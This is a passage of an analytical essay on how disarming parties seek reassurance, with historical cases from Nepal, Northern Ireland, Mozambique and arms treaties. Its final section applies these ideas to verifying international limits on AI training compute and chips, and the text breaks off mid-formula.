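In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the mine ban treaty, and on 1 April Finland announced that it planned to leave too. The four ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that leaving would give his country more ways to prepare for changes in its security. All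 five countries promised to use mines responsibly. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February 2026 for Poland.

Defenders of the treaty, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, replied that mines have limited military value and mostly kill and injure civilians, often years after a war. They added that a ban does little if its members leave when they feel threatened, since that is when they might use the weapon. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

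The treaty's drafters tried to deal with this problem. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The five states left while at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, tried to suspend its obligations in 2025, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

All five states that left the mine ban had a replacement guarantee, because NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Finland joined the ban when it had no allies and left after joining NATO in 2023. The five still saw a need for mines, perhaps because mines can slow an invader until allied troops arrive. Or they may have doubted that their allies would come. We can't tell from their decisions alone which explanation is right.

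### Are states that disarm attacked?

Four states have given up nuclear weapons on their territory: South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Only Ukraine was later invaded. Even if the four cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of invasion would run from about 1 to 81 per cent. Belarus and Kazakhstan received almost the same memorandum as Ukraine on the same day. Belarus is a close Russian ally and Kazakhstan has avoided a break with Moscow, so relations with Russia explain the difference between the three better than their disarmament does.

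The rate also depends on which states count as having disarmed. Including states that abandoned a weapons programme adds Libya, Yugoslavia (which NATO bombed in 1999) and Iraq (which had destroyed its banned weapons before the American-led invasion of 2003). It also adds Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan, none of which has been invaded since. People rarely mention cases like Sweden because nothing happened, and leaving them out makes disarmament look more dangerous. There is also a bias in the other direction, since states such as South Africa may disarm because they already feel safe, which makes disarmament look safer than it would be for a state with a dangerous neighbour.

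Keeping nuclear weapons does not prevent every attack. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, involving at least 13 countries. Of those countries, six had nuclear weapons and only Ukraine had given any up. Some of the six were attackers, but India and Pakistan struck each other and Iran fired missiles at Israel. Moving towards a bomb can also be dangerous, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

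In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009), Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to account for states in dangerous places being more likely to build nuclear weapons. They found that having these weapons raises a state's diplomatic status but makes little difference to whether it gets into military disputes. However, an average over many minor disputes may hide an effect on rare large invasions, which a state in Ukraine's position fears most.

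Nobody can know what would have happened if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. They might have deterred Russia from invading. Russia might also have attacked in the 1990s to stop Ukraine from gaining control of them, as Fearon's logic of preventive war suggests. Or Western governments might have refused to help a poor country that kept nuclear weapons against their wishes. In Libya's case, Gaddafi would first have had to build a working weapon between 2003 and 2011 without anyone stopping him.

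Both cases show how long exposure can last. A little over 19 years passed between the Budapest Memorandum and the seizure of Crimea, and more than seven between Libya's decision and the bombing. In the models of alternating steps, danger is greatest while one side waits for the other's reply. But a state that disarms alone may get no reply, so it stays exposed unless relations improve or it finds other protection. Ukrainians who felt safe in 1996 could have judged the next few years correctly and still underestimated the danger over the next few decades.

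### Guarantees and the pursuit of nuclear weapons

Researchers have more cases for studying whether protected states are less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but early results disagreed. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) found that countries were more likely to seek them if they had a rival state and less likely if they were allied with a great power. Jo and Gartzke (2007) found little sign that having a nuclear-armed ally kept states from starting a programme.

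In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber combined statistics on states since 1945 with a study of South Korea, and concluded that guarantees make states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. It gave up the programme under American pressure later in the decade, while most of the remaining American troops stayed.

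These results are fragile, because only ten states have built nuclear weapons and researchers disagree about when others started trying. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested factors from earlier studies and found that most were little help in predicting which states would seek the bomb. States also don't receive guarantees at random. The United States may protect countries it cares about and also press them harder not to build weapons, so researchers could mistake the effect of the pressure for an effect of the protection.

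Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions in the 1960s because it depended on American protection, which Washington threatened to withdraw. That kind of restraint requires an ally with troops and a treaty commitment that it could take away. Britain and the United States had no such leverage over Ukraine after 1996 because they had given it little protection that they could threaten to withdraw.

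## What can reassure parties when nobody will protect them?

West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions with an ally's troops on its soil. Most parties that disarm have no such protection and must rely on arrangements that provide only part of it. A strong ally can deal with many kinds of threat, but each of these arrangements addresses a particular fear, so a party that gets the wrong one may feel no safer.

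### Inspection

Inspection answers the fear that a rival is secretly keeping or making weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out how good it has to be. In their model, A watches B, which may try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, which improves B's position by *G*. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. B loses the benefits of the deal, worth at most *S*, if A catches it or if it succeeds and its new weapons become obvious. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B can be trusted to comply if

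[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If an attempt succeeds one time in five, A needs a 12.5 per cent chance of detecting a failed one. If it succeeds two times in five, A needs a 50 per cent chance. A party therefore has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can rearm faster.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for missiles also see how soldiers defend it. If A gets enough access, it may gain more by using this knowledge to attack than by keeping the deal. If A needs a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but any access that gives it more than a 40 per cent chance would also make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

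This trade-off helps explain why the naval treaty of 1922 had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to let them in. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

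Coe and Vaynman also tested their argument on Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American-led invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also protected his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Saddam may have been trying to avoid assassination.

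Other researchers explain Iraq's behaviour differently. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter based partly on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, argues that he mainly doubted that any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. The chapter finds that fear for the regime's survival mattered more after 1998, when Washington had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam ruled. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that each new admission about past weapons made sanctions relief less likely, as did continued denial. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates.

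These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Less intrusive inspections would have helped if Saddam mainly feared spies, while a believable promise to lift sanctions would have helped if he mainly feared getting nothing in return. Neither would have been enough if Washington was determined to remove him. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

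Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without learning a party's other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. At a production site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without learning the design of other missiles. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a party is complying could also protect secrets. But both sides have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret, and after the CIA infiltrated the UN's inspection teams, Iraq had little reason to trust them.

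### Storage or destruction

A party that locks its weapons away instead of destroying them can get them back if the deal fails. This makes the step less frightening for that party but more worrying for its rival, which has to consider how quickly the party could rearm. The same trade-off applies to any step that is easy to reverse.

After Nepal's civil war ended in 2006, both sides put weapons in storage. The Maoist rebels locked theirs in containers and kept the keys while the UN monitored the sites, according to *Disarmament*, part of the Peace Accords Matrix, a database that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements. The army stored the same number of weapons, 2,855, and UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* reports that they were of equivalent types and under identical arrangements. According to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese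 army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*, inspectors put a barcode on each weapon, and cameras and monitors watched the army's containers around the clock.

The arrangement survived the UN mission's departure in January 2011, but by May the Nepali Congress, a rival party, was demanding that the Maoists hand over the stored weapons. The Maoists refused to give up the keys until later that year, and the army took control of the containers in April 2012. During those years the Maoists could have quickly taken their weapons back, but they never did. Nepal shows that storage can work while former enemies negotiate, but we can't tell from this case whether the Maoists would have gone back to war if they had destroyed their weapons at the start.

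The IRA also began with storage. Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa inspected several of its arms dumps and wrote in *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000) that the weapons "cannot be used without our detection". David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, accepted the inspections as a way to build confidence but wanted a timetable for putting the weapons permanently out of use, according to The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble*. Detection would warn unionists if the IRA took its guns back, but would not prevent that.

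### A worked example of reversibility

Suppose A and B have each cut from 100 weapons to 40, and an attack is worthwhile at a ratio of 2 to 1. A side can recover its other 60 weapons in 10 days (six a day) if it stored them, but needs 300 days to replace them (five days per weapon) if it destroyed them. Secret rearmament takes 30 days to detect.

The table shows how long A would be exposed in two situations. In one, B complies at first and later rearms in secret. In the other, A discovers that B has been hiding 60 extra weapons all along, and both sides then rearm as fast as they can.

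| What happened to the 60 weapons | If B rearms in secret | If B was already hiding 60 more |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stored them | 25 days, from day 7 to day 32 | 3 days after the discovery |
| Both sides destroyed them | Never | 100 days after the discovery |
| A destroyed its weapons and B stored its own | 73 days, from day 7 to day 80 | 200 days after the discovery |

When both sides have stored their weapons, B reaches 80 weapons on day 7 and has all 100 back by day 10. A learns this on day 30 and needs another two days to recover enough to be safe. When both have destroyed theirs, B has made only six new weapons by day 30, and A can then rebuild at the same pace.

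Storage therefore protects A better if B has already cheated, while destruction protects A better against future cheating. A does worst if it destroys its weapons while B only stores its own, so a party should be wary of an agreement that treats storage and destruction as the same step.

Faster detection would remove much of the danger of storage. If A found out within six days, B would have at most 76 weapons, and A could then recover its own just as fast. If both sides had destroyed their weapons instead of storing them, A could take almost 200 days to find out and still be safe. Storage needs constant monitoring, but only of a few known buildings, so inspectors don't have to search the whole country and learn its secrets.

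### Equal remaining force

A party that fears falling behind partway through the reductions can ask that the two sides be evenly matched after every step. *Necessary Condition*, guidance from the United States Institute of Peace, recommends that warring parties disarm at comparable rates to avoid a sudden change in the balance of power.

Comparable rates of reduction are enough only if the two sides start out roughly equal. In the earlier example with 150 and 100 weapons, equal cuts of 50 left the weaker side exposed, so a schedule should set what each side keeps as well as what it gives up. Nepal's did not. Both sides stored 2,855 weapons, but the army had some 90,000 soldiers and kept most of its arms. The equal numbers probably reassured the Maoists more about the army's willingness to accept the same treatment as they had than about the military balance.

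Two sides left with the same number of weapons may still be unequal. Forty rifles are less powerful than 40 machine guns, and a side with a factory can rearm faster than one that has to smuggle in its weapons. A stronger side may also refuse to give up more than its rival, because it would lose an advantage it may have fought to win.

### Simultaneous and uniform coverage

Disarming everyone at once addresses the fear of neighbours who still have guns, which was very common in Jonglei. But Duke and Rouw point out that even a campaign covering all of Jonglei would not have reached traditional enemies in neighbouring states. Some people also expected armed young men in their own area to keep their guns while everyone else complied.

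A government with few soldiers usually can't disarm a whole region at once. It could disarm both sides of one dispute, then move to the next pair of hostile neighbours. This would work where raids come mainly from one direction, but a community with enemies on three sides would remain exposed on the other two.

Visiting every county is not enough either. If soldiers collect half the guns in one county and nearly all in another, the second county may be in more danger than before.

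### Buffer zones

A buffer zone is an area between rivals where neither may bring armed people. It addresses the fear of a sudden attack by giving defenders more time to respond. If raiders walk 40 kilometres a day, a zone of that width gives a village up to a day's warning, provided someone sees them enter it and can call for help.

Communities in Jonglei asked for zones at places they had chosen, and representatives from Akobo proposed specific locations. They also wanted the authorities to return stolen cattle, which would remove one motive for revenge. These proposals are evidence of what frightened people wanted, but they don't establish whether the measures would have worked.

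The Sinai peninsula offers stronger evidence. Egypt's 1979 peace treaty with Israel limits Egyptian forces there, with stricter limits closer to the Israeli border, and multinational observers have monitored the zones since 1982. The two countries have not gone to war since, but American aid gives both other reasons to keep the peace. Sinai also has few inhabitants near much of the border, whereas a buffer zone in Jonglei could take away the dry-season pasture that herders were fighting over.

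### Removing offensive weapons first

If both sides give up the means of attack before the means of defence, each may feel safe with a smaller force. In the first worked example, hills and fortifications let A cut its force to 34 weapons against 100, and a ban on trucks and mortars could have the same effect.

Nepal allowed the Maoists to keep some weapons for defence. Of the 3,475 weapons the UN had registered, 2,855 were in storage, 524 stayed at the Maoists' camps, and 96 were for guards protecting their leaders. Everyone therefore knew how many guns the guards were supposed to have.

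Few weapons are useful only for defence, and many civilian goods can be used in an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe how governments between the world wars doubted that they could limit air forces, because civilian aircraft could be turned into bombers. At the Geneva disarmament conference that opened in 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons counted as offensive. A rule about where weapons may be kept is easier to check. For example, a rifle in a guardhouse is mainly defensive, and other parties can treat its disappearance as a warning.

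### A share in government or command

A former rebel movement that disarms may fear the government's army and police more than any rival militia. Giving its members cabinet posts and army commands can reassure it, because they would hear about a planned attack early and might be able to stop it. These positions would also help the movement make the government keep its other promises. Political scientists who disagree with Walter's emphasis on outside guarantors argue that such institutions can build enough trust for former enemies to disarm. Peace also tends to last longer when a settlement divides more kinds of power among the parties.

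In Nepal, the Maoists gave up the keys to their weapons containers days after one of their leaders, Baburam Bhattarai, became prime minister in August 2011. AsiaNews' *Nepal’s Maoist guerrillas to hand over weapons* quotes another Maoist leader as saying they had promised to do so once they led a coalition government. According to BBC's *Nepal's former Maoist rebels hand over their weapons*, their commanders gave the keys to a special committee responsible for the former fighters.

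Nepal is unusually favourable, because few rebel movements win the leadership of the government they fought. Mozambique's former rebels, RENAMO, have never won a national election. Posts that depend on winning elections offer little security to a party that expects to lose. Guaranteed posts may not help much either if the president can dismiss the people in them or give the real orders through someone else.

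### Exit and pause clauses

A party may fear being trapped in an agreement that becomes dangerous. An exit clause lets it leave after giving notice, and a pause clause lets it delay its next step without leaving. Both clauses make it easier to start reductions, but they also give the rival another way out of its commitments.

The notice should be long enough for the other side to recover. Suppose that A has destroyed 60 weapons, B has stored 60, and B must give notice before taking any out of storage. If A can start rebuilding as soon as it receives the notice, just over 40 days' notice will keep A safe. New START's three months would be more than enough here but offer little protection to a state that needs years to build a submarine.

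A pause is safest when both sides have completed the same step. If A and B each have 60 weapons and B pauses, neither is exposed. But if A has already cut to 40 while B still has 100, a pause by B prolongs A's danger. One remedy is to let A reverse its last cut whenever B pauses, which is easy if A stored the weapons it removed and nearly impossible if it destroyed them.

States use exit clauses. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts how the Clinton administration tried and failed to amend the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and how President George W. Bush then abandoned it to build such defences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* names three other abandoned treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe, and says they had made East–West competition more stable and predictable.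 Nearly every modern arms treaty has an exit clause, so it is hard to tell how much these clauses encouraged states to join.

A pause clause in New START could have set a time limit on Russia's suspension of inspections and specified which obligations continued, though Russia might have ignored those terms too.

### Tolerated hedges

One possible reassurance is a hedge, which is something a party keeps back in case the agreement fails. The political scientist Joanna Spear suggested in 2002 that limited deception about disarmament may make a settlement more stable if hidden weapons make the factions feel less vulnerable. A commander who keeps a few crates of rifles hidden in the forest may be willing to send most of his men home, but he might refuse to begin if he had to give up every weapon.

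Weapons that a party holds back for its own protection are also useful for an attack, and the other side may not wait to find out what they are for. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA held back troops and weapons after the 1991 peace agreement, then returned to war when it lost the election the following year.

Weapons kept secretly as a hedge can damage trust when they are discovered, as happened in El Salvador. In December 1992, the UN verified that the former rebels, the FMLN, had handed over all their weapons. In May 1993, a secret FMLN dump in Nicaragua holding tons of weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, exploded. The FMLN then gave up 120 more hidden stores in three countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to the FMLN that its deception raised "very serious questions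 of trust", the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, and the government campaigned to have the party barred from politics.

Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire* notes that the discovery did not restart the war. Later that year, illegal armed groups murdered several former FMLN fighters, so the fear that led the FMLN to hide weapons had some basis. The FMLN lost a good deal of trust, but it had time to rebuild it by surrendering its other weapons stores.

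Mozambique is the strongest case for tolerating weapons kept back as a hedge, though it also shows the danger. The 1992 peace agreement called for RENAMO and the governing party, FRELIMO, to disarm and form a joint army. Littlejohn's *Secret Stockpiles* describes how mistrust between them limited weapons collection and left RENAMO with hidden stores. A member of the UN's electoral team recalled in the Mail & Guardian that many fighters had hidden their better weapons, for personal gain or collective security.

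Mozambique had no large-scale fighting for about two decades after the agreement. This fits Spear's argument, but other things may have kept the peace. *Organizational Disruption and Change in Mozambique's Peace Process* points out that the UN dispersed RENAMO's fighters even though it failed to disarm them. With its soldiers scattered across the country, RENAMO would have found it harder to restart the war, whatever weapons it had buried.

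RENAMO also used its hidden weapons to bargain. It periodically threatened to return to war, and Littlejohn writes that the weapons made these threats credible. They may have helped RENAMO accept peace in 1992, but they also made it easier to fight again when violence broke out in 2013. That fighting continued into 2015, though on a much smaller scale than in the civil war. Discussing a later disarmament programme, Chatham House expected RENAMO to keep hidden arms "as an insurance policy" and recommended building political confidence and economic opportunity so that RENAMO would gradually stop needing an armed wing.

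Something like this may have happened in Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, after its civil war. Former fighters locked many of their guns in sealed boxes, but some stopped fighting and kept their own. *The "latecomers" of Bougainville* (Bajon, 2023) describes how these men handed in hundreds of weapons in 2018 and 2019, before a referendum on independence and while an amnesty was still available. Other armed men kept their weapons and continued to fight, and in the early years an outsider might not have known which group a man with a hidden rifle belonged to.

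The number of hidden weapons a party can tolerate depends on how many weapons are declared. If A and B each declare 40 weapons, B can hide 39 more and still have fewer than twice as many as A, but if each declares 10, B can hide only nine. A mediator who ignores a small hidden stock early on may therefore have to deal with it later, even if it hasn't grown.

An openly agreed hedge avoids much of this trouble. The Maoist guards' registered guns gave Maoist leaders some protection, and no one could later discover the guns and accuse the Maoists of cheating. Walter's finding about visible weapons is consistent with this. But an open hedge won't satisfy a party that expects its rival to seize whatever it can see.

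### Matching remedies to fears

| Fear | Substitute most likely to help | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is hiding weapons | Inspection | Inspectors cannot enter important sites |
| Inspectors will expose our weaknesses | Sensors or neutral inspectors who report only on compliance | Unrelated military secrets reach the rival |
| The rival has already cheated and we cannot recover in time | Storage under constant monitoring | Cameras fail, seals break or the sides argue over keys |
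| The rival could take its weapons back within days | Destruction by both sides | A side buys weapons or reopens a factory |
| We will fall behind partway through | Equal remaining force after every step | One side can rearm much faster than the other |
| Our neighbours will still have guns | Simultaneous and uniform coverage | Raids come from places that collectors missed |
| The rival will attack without warning | A buffer zone | Armed people enter and nobody responds |
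| The rival can still mount an attack | Removing offensive weapons first | Guards' weapons leave their posts, or trucks gather near the border |
| The state will turn on us | A share in government or command | Our ministers and officers learn of decisions afterwards |
| We cannot leave a bad agreement | An exit clause with enough notice | The rival prepares to rearm before giving notice |
| Something will go wrong that nobody has planned for | A small, openly agreed hedge | The hedge grows, or its owner uses it to make threats |

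## How would staged limits on AI capabilities affect rivals' sense of security?

Most proposals for limiting AI would let states keep the systems they have but stop them from building stronger ones. This should frighten states less than scrapping missiles would, because they keep the protection they already rely on. But a state that expects AI to determine who wins future wars may still feel exposed if it stops building stronger systems and can't tell whether its rival has stopped too.

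A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can run a copy and no one can recall it.

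An agreement could limit several things, and for each it could either stop growth or remove what exists.

| What to limit | Stopping growth | Removing what exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban new training runs above a certain size | Delete models that took more |
| Chips | Stop making or exporting them | Scrap them |
| Research | Ban work on more capable models | Hardly possible, because researchers remember what they know |
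| Dangerous functions | Don't train models to do more dangerous things | Retrain models to refuse, or block such requests |
| Deployed systems | Release no new ones | Withdraw them from users |

In the example where A and B have 100 weapons each, a freeze keeps them at that level. A is in danger only if B secretly builds up to 200, so A's safety depends on how quickly B can do that and how soon A finds out.

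### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty for such a freeze in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

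A limit on the size of training runs constrains AI capabilities less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could reach a level that takes nine times as much compute today. The treaty would therefore also ban research on more capable general models. To make compliance easier to check, owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

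A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military attack. This threat gives smaller members something like a replacement guarantee. The United States and China would have no stronger power to protect them, so each would have to rely on what it could do to the other.

### Who is exposed at each stage?

An appendix to the treaty describes six stages by which governments might reach it, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. They don't say who would be exposed at each stage, so the last column is an inference.

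| Stage | What governments do | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First steps | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips | Hardly anyone, since both keep all their capabilities |
| 2. Transparency | Open secure channels, report yearly on important systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | A side that reports honestly, because it shows its rival what to sabotage and how far behind it is |
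| 3. Preparing limits | Negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used | A side that slows down early while its rival trains as much as it can before the ban |
| 4. Treaty in force | Ban large training runs and monitor chips | The leader, which can no longer extend its lead, and any side that declares all its chips while the other hides some |
| 5. Safety work | Keep the limits while researchers try to make superintelligence safe | Both sides, increasingly so if secret training gets easier |
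| 6. Superintelligence | Build it safely | The side with less control over it |

The first three stages here don't limit anyone's training, and the fourth imposes the whole limit, whereas START lowered its ceiling on warheads three times. The early stages can build trust, but they don't spread the risk over smaller steps, so the parties still face something like Walter's threshold when the treaty takes effect.

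The first stage may not build much trust. In Kydd's model, a step can be so easy that it doesn't show whether a party is peaceful, and a government that planned to cheat could sign a declaration as readily as an honest one. The second stage is a better test, because a cheat would have to leave sites off its list of data centres and hope that the other side's satellites and spies did not find them.

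### Finding the chips

The fourth stage has its own steps, because inspectors would start with the largest groups of chips. The middle column shows how long each group would take to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the limit | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
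| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the largest sites, inspectors would arrive at about the time when a training run started on the first day could exceed the limit. But the schedule is based on each group of chips working alone. Ten hidden groups of 100 chips could together reach the limit in 12 days if linking them did not slow them down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this kind of distributed training as a reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

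Many chips have already escaped tracking. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If only 1,000 stayed hidden, a training run on them could exceed the limit in 12 days. That run would violate the treaty without threatening anyone, because it would be a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about 32 years on those 1,000 chips, though only four months on 100,000. Because only a large violation would be dangerous, the low limit gives the parties a margin of safety in which a smaller violation serves as a warning. Better training methods would shrink that margin.

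Governments may disagree about why chips are missing. A state could say that they were lost or broken, and its rival could not disprove this. One remedy is a chip that stops working unless the authorities keep renewing its licence.

### A four-month gap

Breakout in AI means quickly resuming forbidden training, openly or in secret. Suppose rivals A and B both stop this training, and B secretly resumes. If A needs three months to detect this and one month to restart its own training, B gains four months of progress.

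In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. If both sides had stopped at 16-hour tasks and B then resumed development, B would reach 32-hour tasks before A began to respond. If detection took seven months instead of three, B would reach 64-hour tasks.

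This probably overstates B's gain. A secret programme would have fewer chips than the open industry whose progress Anthropic measured, and it could not freely hire or publish.

The gap also matters more to the side that starts behind. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China cheated for four months, the United States would still be three months ahead when it restarted, but if the United States cheated for as long, China would be 11 months behind. On these figures, China has more reason to insist on quick detection, while the United States can safely wait longer, much as the side with 150 weapons could safely cut first. American officials may still worry more if they think any Chinese gain is permanent.

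The draft treaty leaves the world's chips in place so people can keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes breakout quicker. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Chips in a monitored data centre are like Nepal's stored rifles, which their owners could have taken back quickly.

The proposed rules for leaving also differ. Under the draft treaty, a state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. This protects the other members but would do little to reassure a state that fears being trapped in a bad deal. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up.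 Finke's agreement would also end after five years unless the parties accepted conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. A known end date is risky because developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

### Quick to break, quick to answer

*Part III* of a series on hardware for AI agreements (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that being easy to break can make a deal more stable, even though it sounds insecure. The series proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip has been doing or block forbidden uses.

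Chips that block violations seem safer than chips that only report them, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. If the chips only report, either side can defect at any time, but the other can respond as soon as it finds out, so the first to defect gains only a small lead. This resembles Lockwood and Thomas's finding that a little reversibility helps, and it likewise requires that both sides can reverse equally fast.

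Aarne and Petrie express this as an inequality. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *r* the risk that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *p* the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

*W*(1 − *r*)*p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Between evenly matched rivals, a head start would have to raise that chance from 50 to 74 per cent to break the agreement. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. A government that values winning that highly and sees no risk of catastrophe would defect for any head start.

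The leader may never join. If it expects to win the race 80 per cent of the time and *W* is 1.5, it gains from joining only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing side could offer the leader concessions.

Aarne and Petrie's model makes agreements look safer in one respect, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose to another state than to an AI system has less to fear from racing than the model implies. An agreement that only reports violations can also collapse suddenly, because both sides would still have all their chips and could right away use them for training methods they had agreed to avoid. If a few hours of cheating were enough to win, even an immediate response would come too late, though Aarne and Petrie do not currently find such a quick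 win plausible.

### A margin that shrinks during the pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" and says that without it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

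Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether that worry would really go away during the plan's pause, which lasts from 2035 to 2040. In his model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

months, where *G* is the gap between them, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower has less and less left to learn as it gets closer. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that stops therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

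The leader's margin shrinks even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Detecting a violation ten months after it began would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. The growth in chips causes this decline, so a treaty that limited chip production as well as training should slow it.

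Monitoring can make up for a shorter margin, at a cost. In Gan's model a deal is possible if

*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

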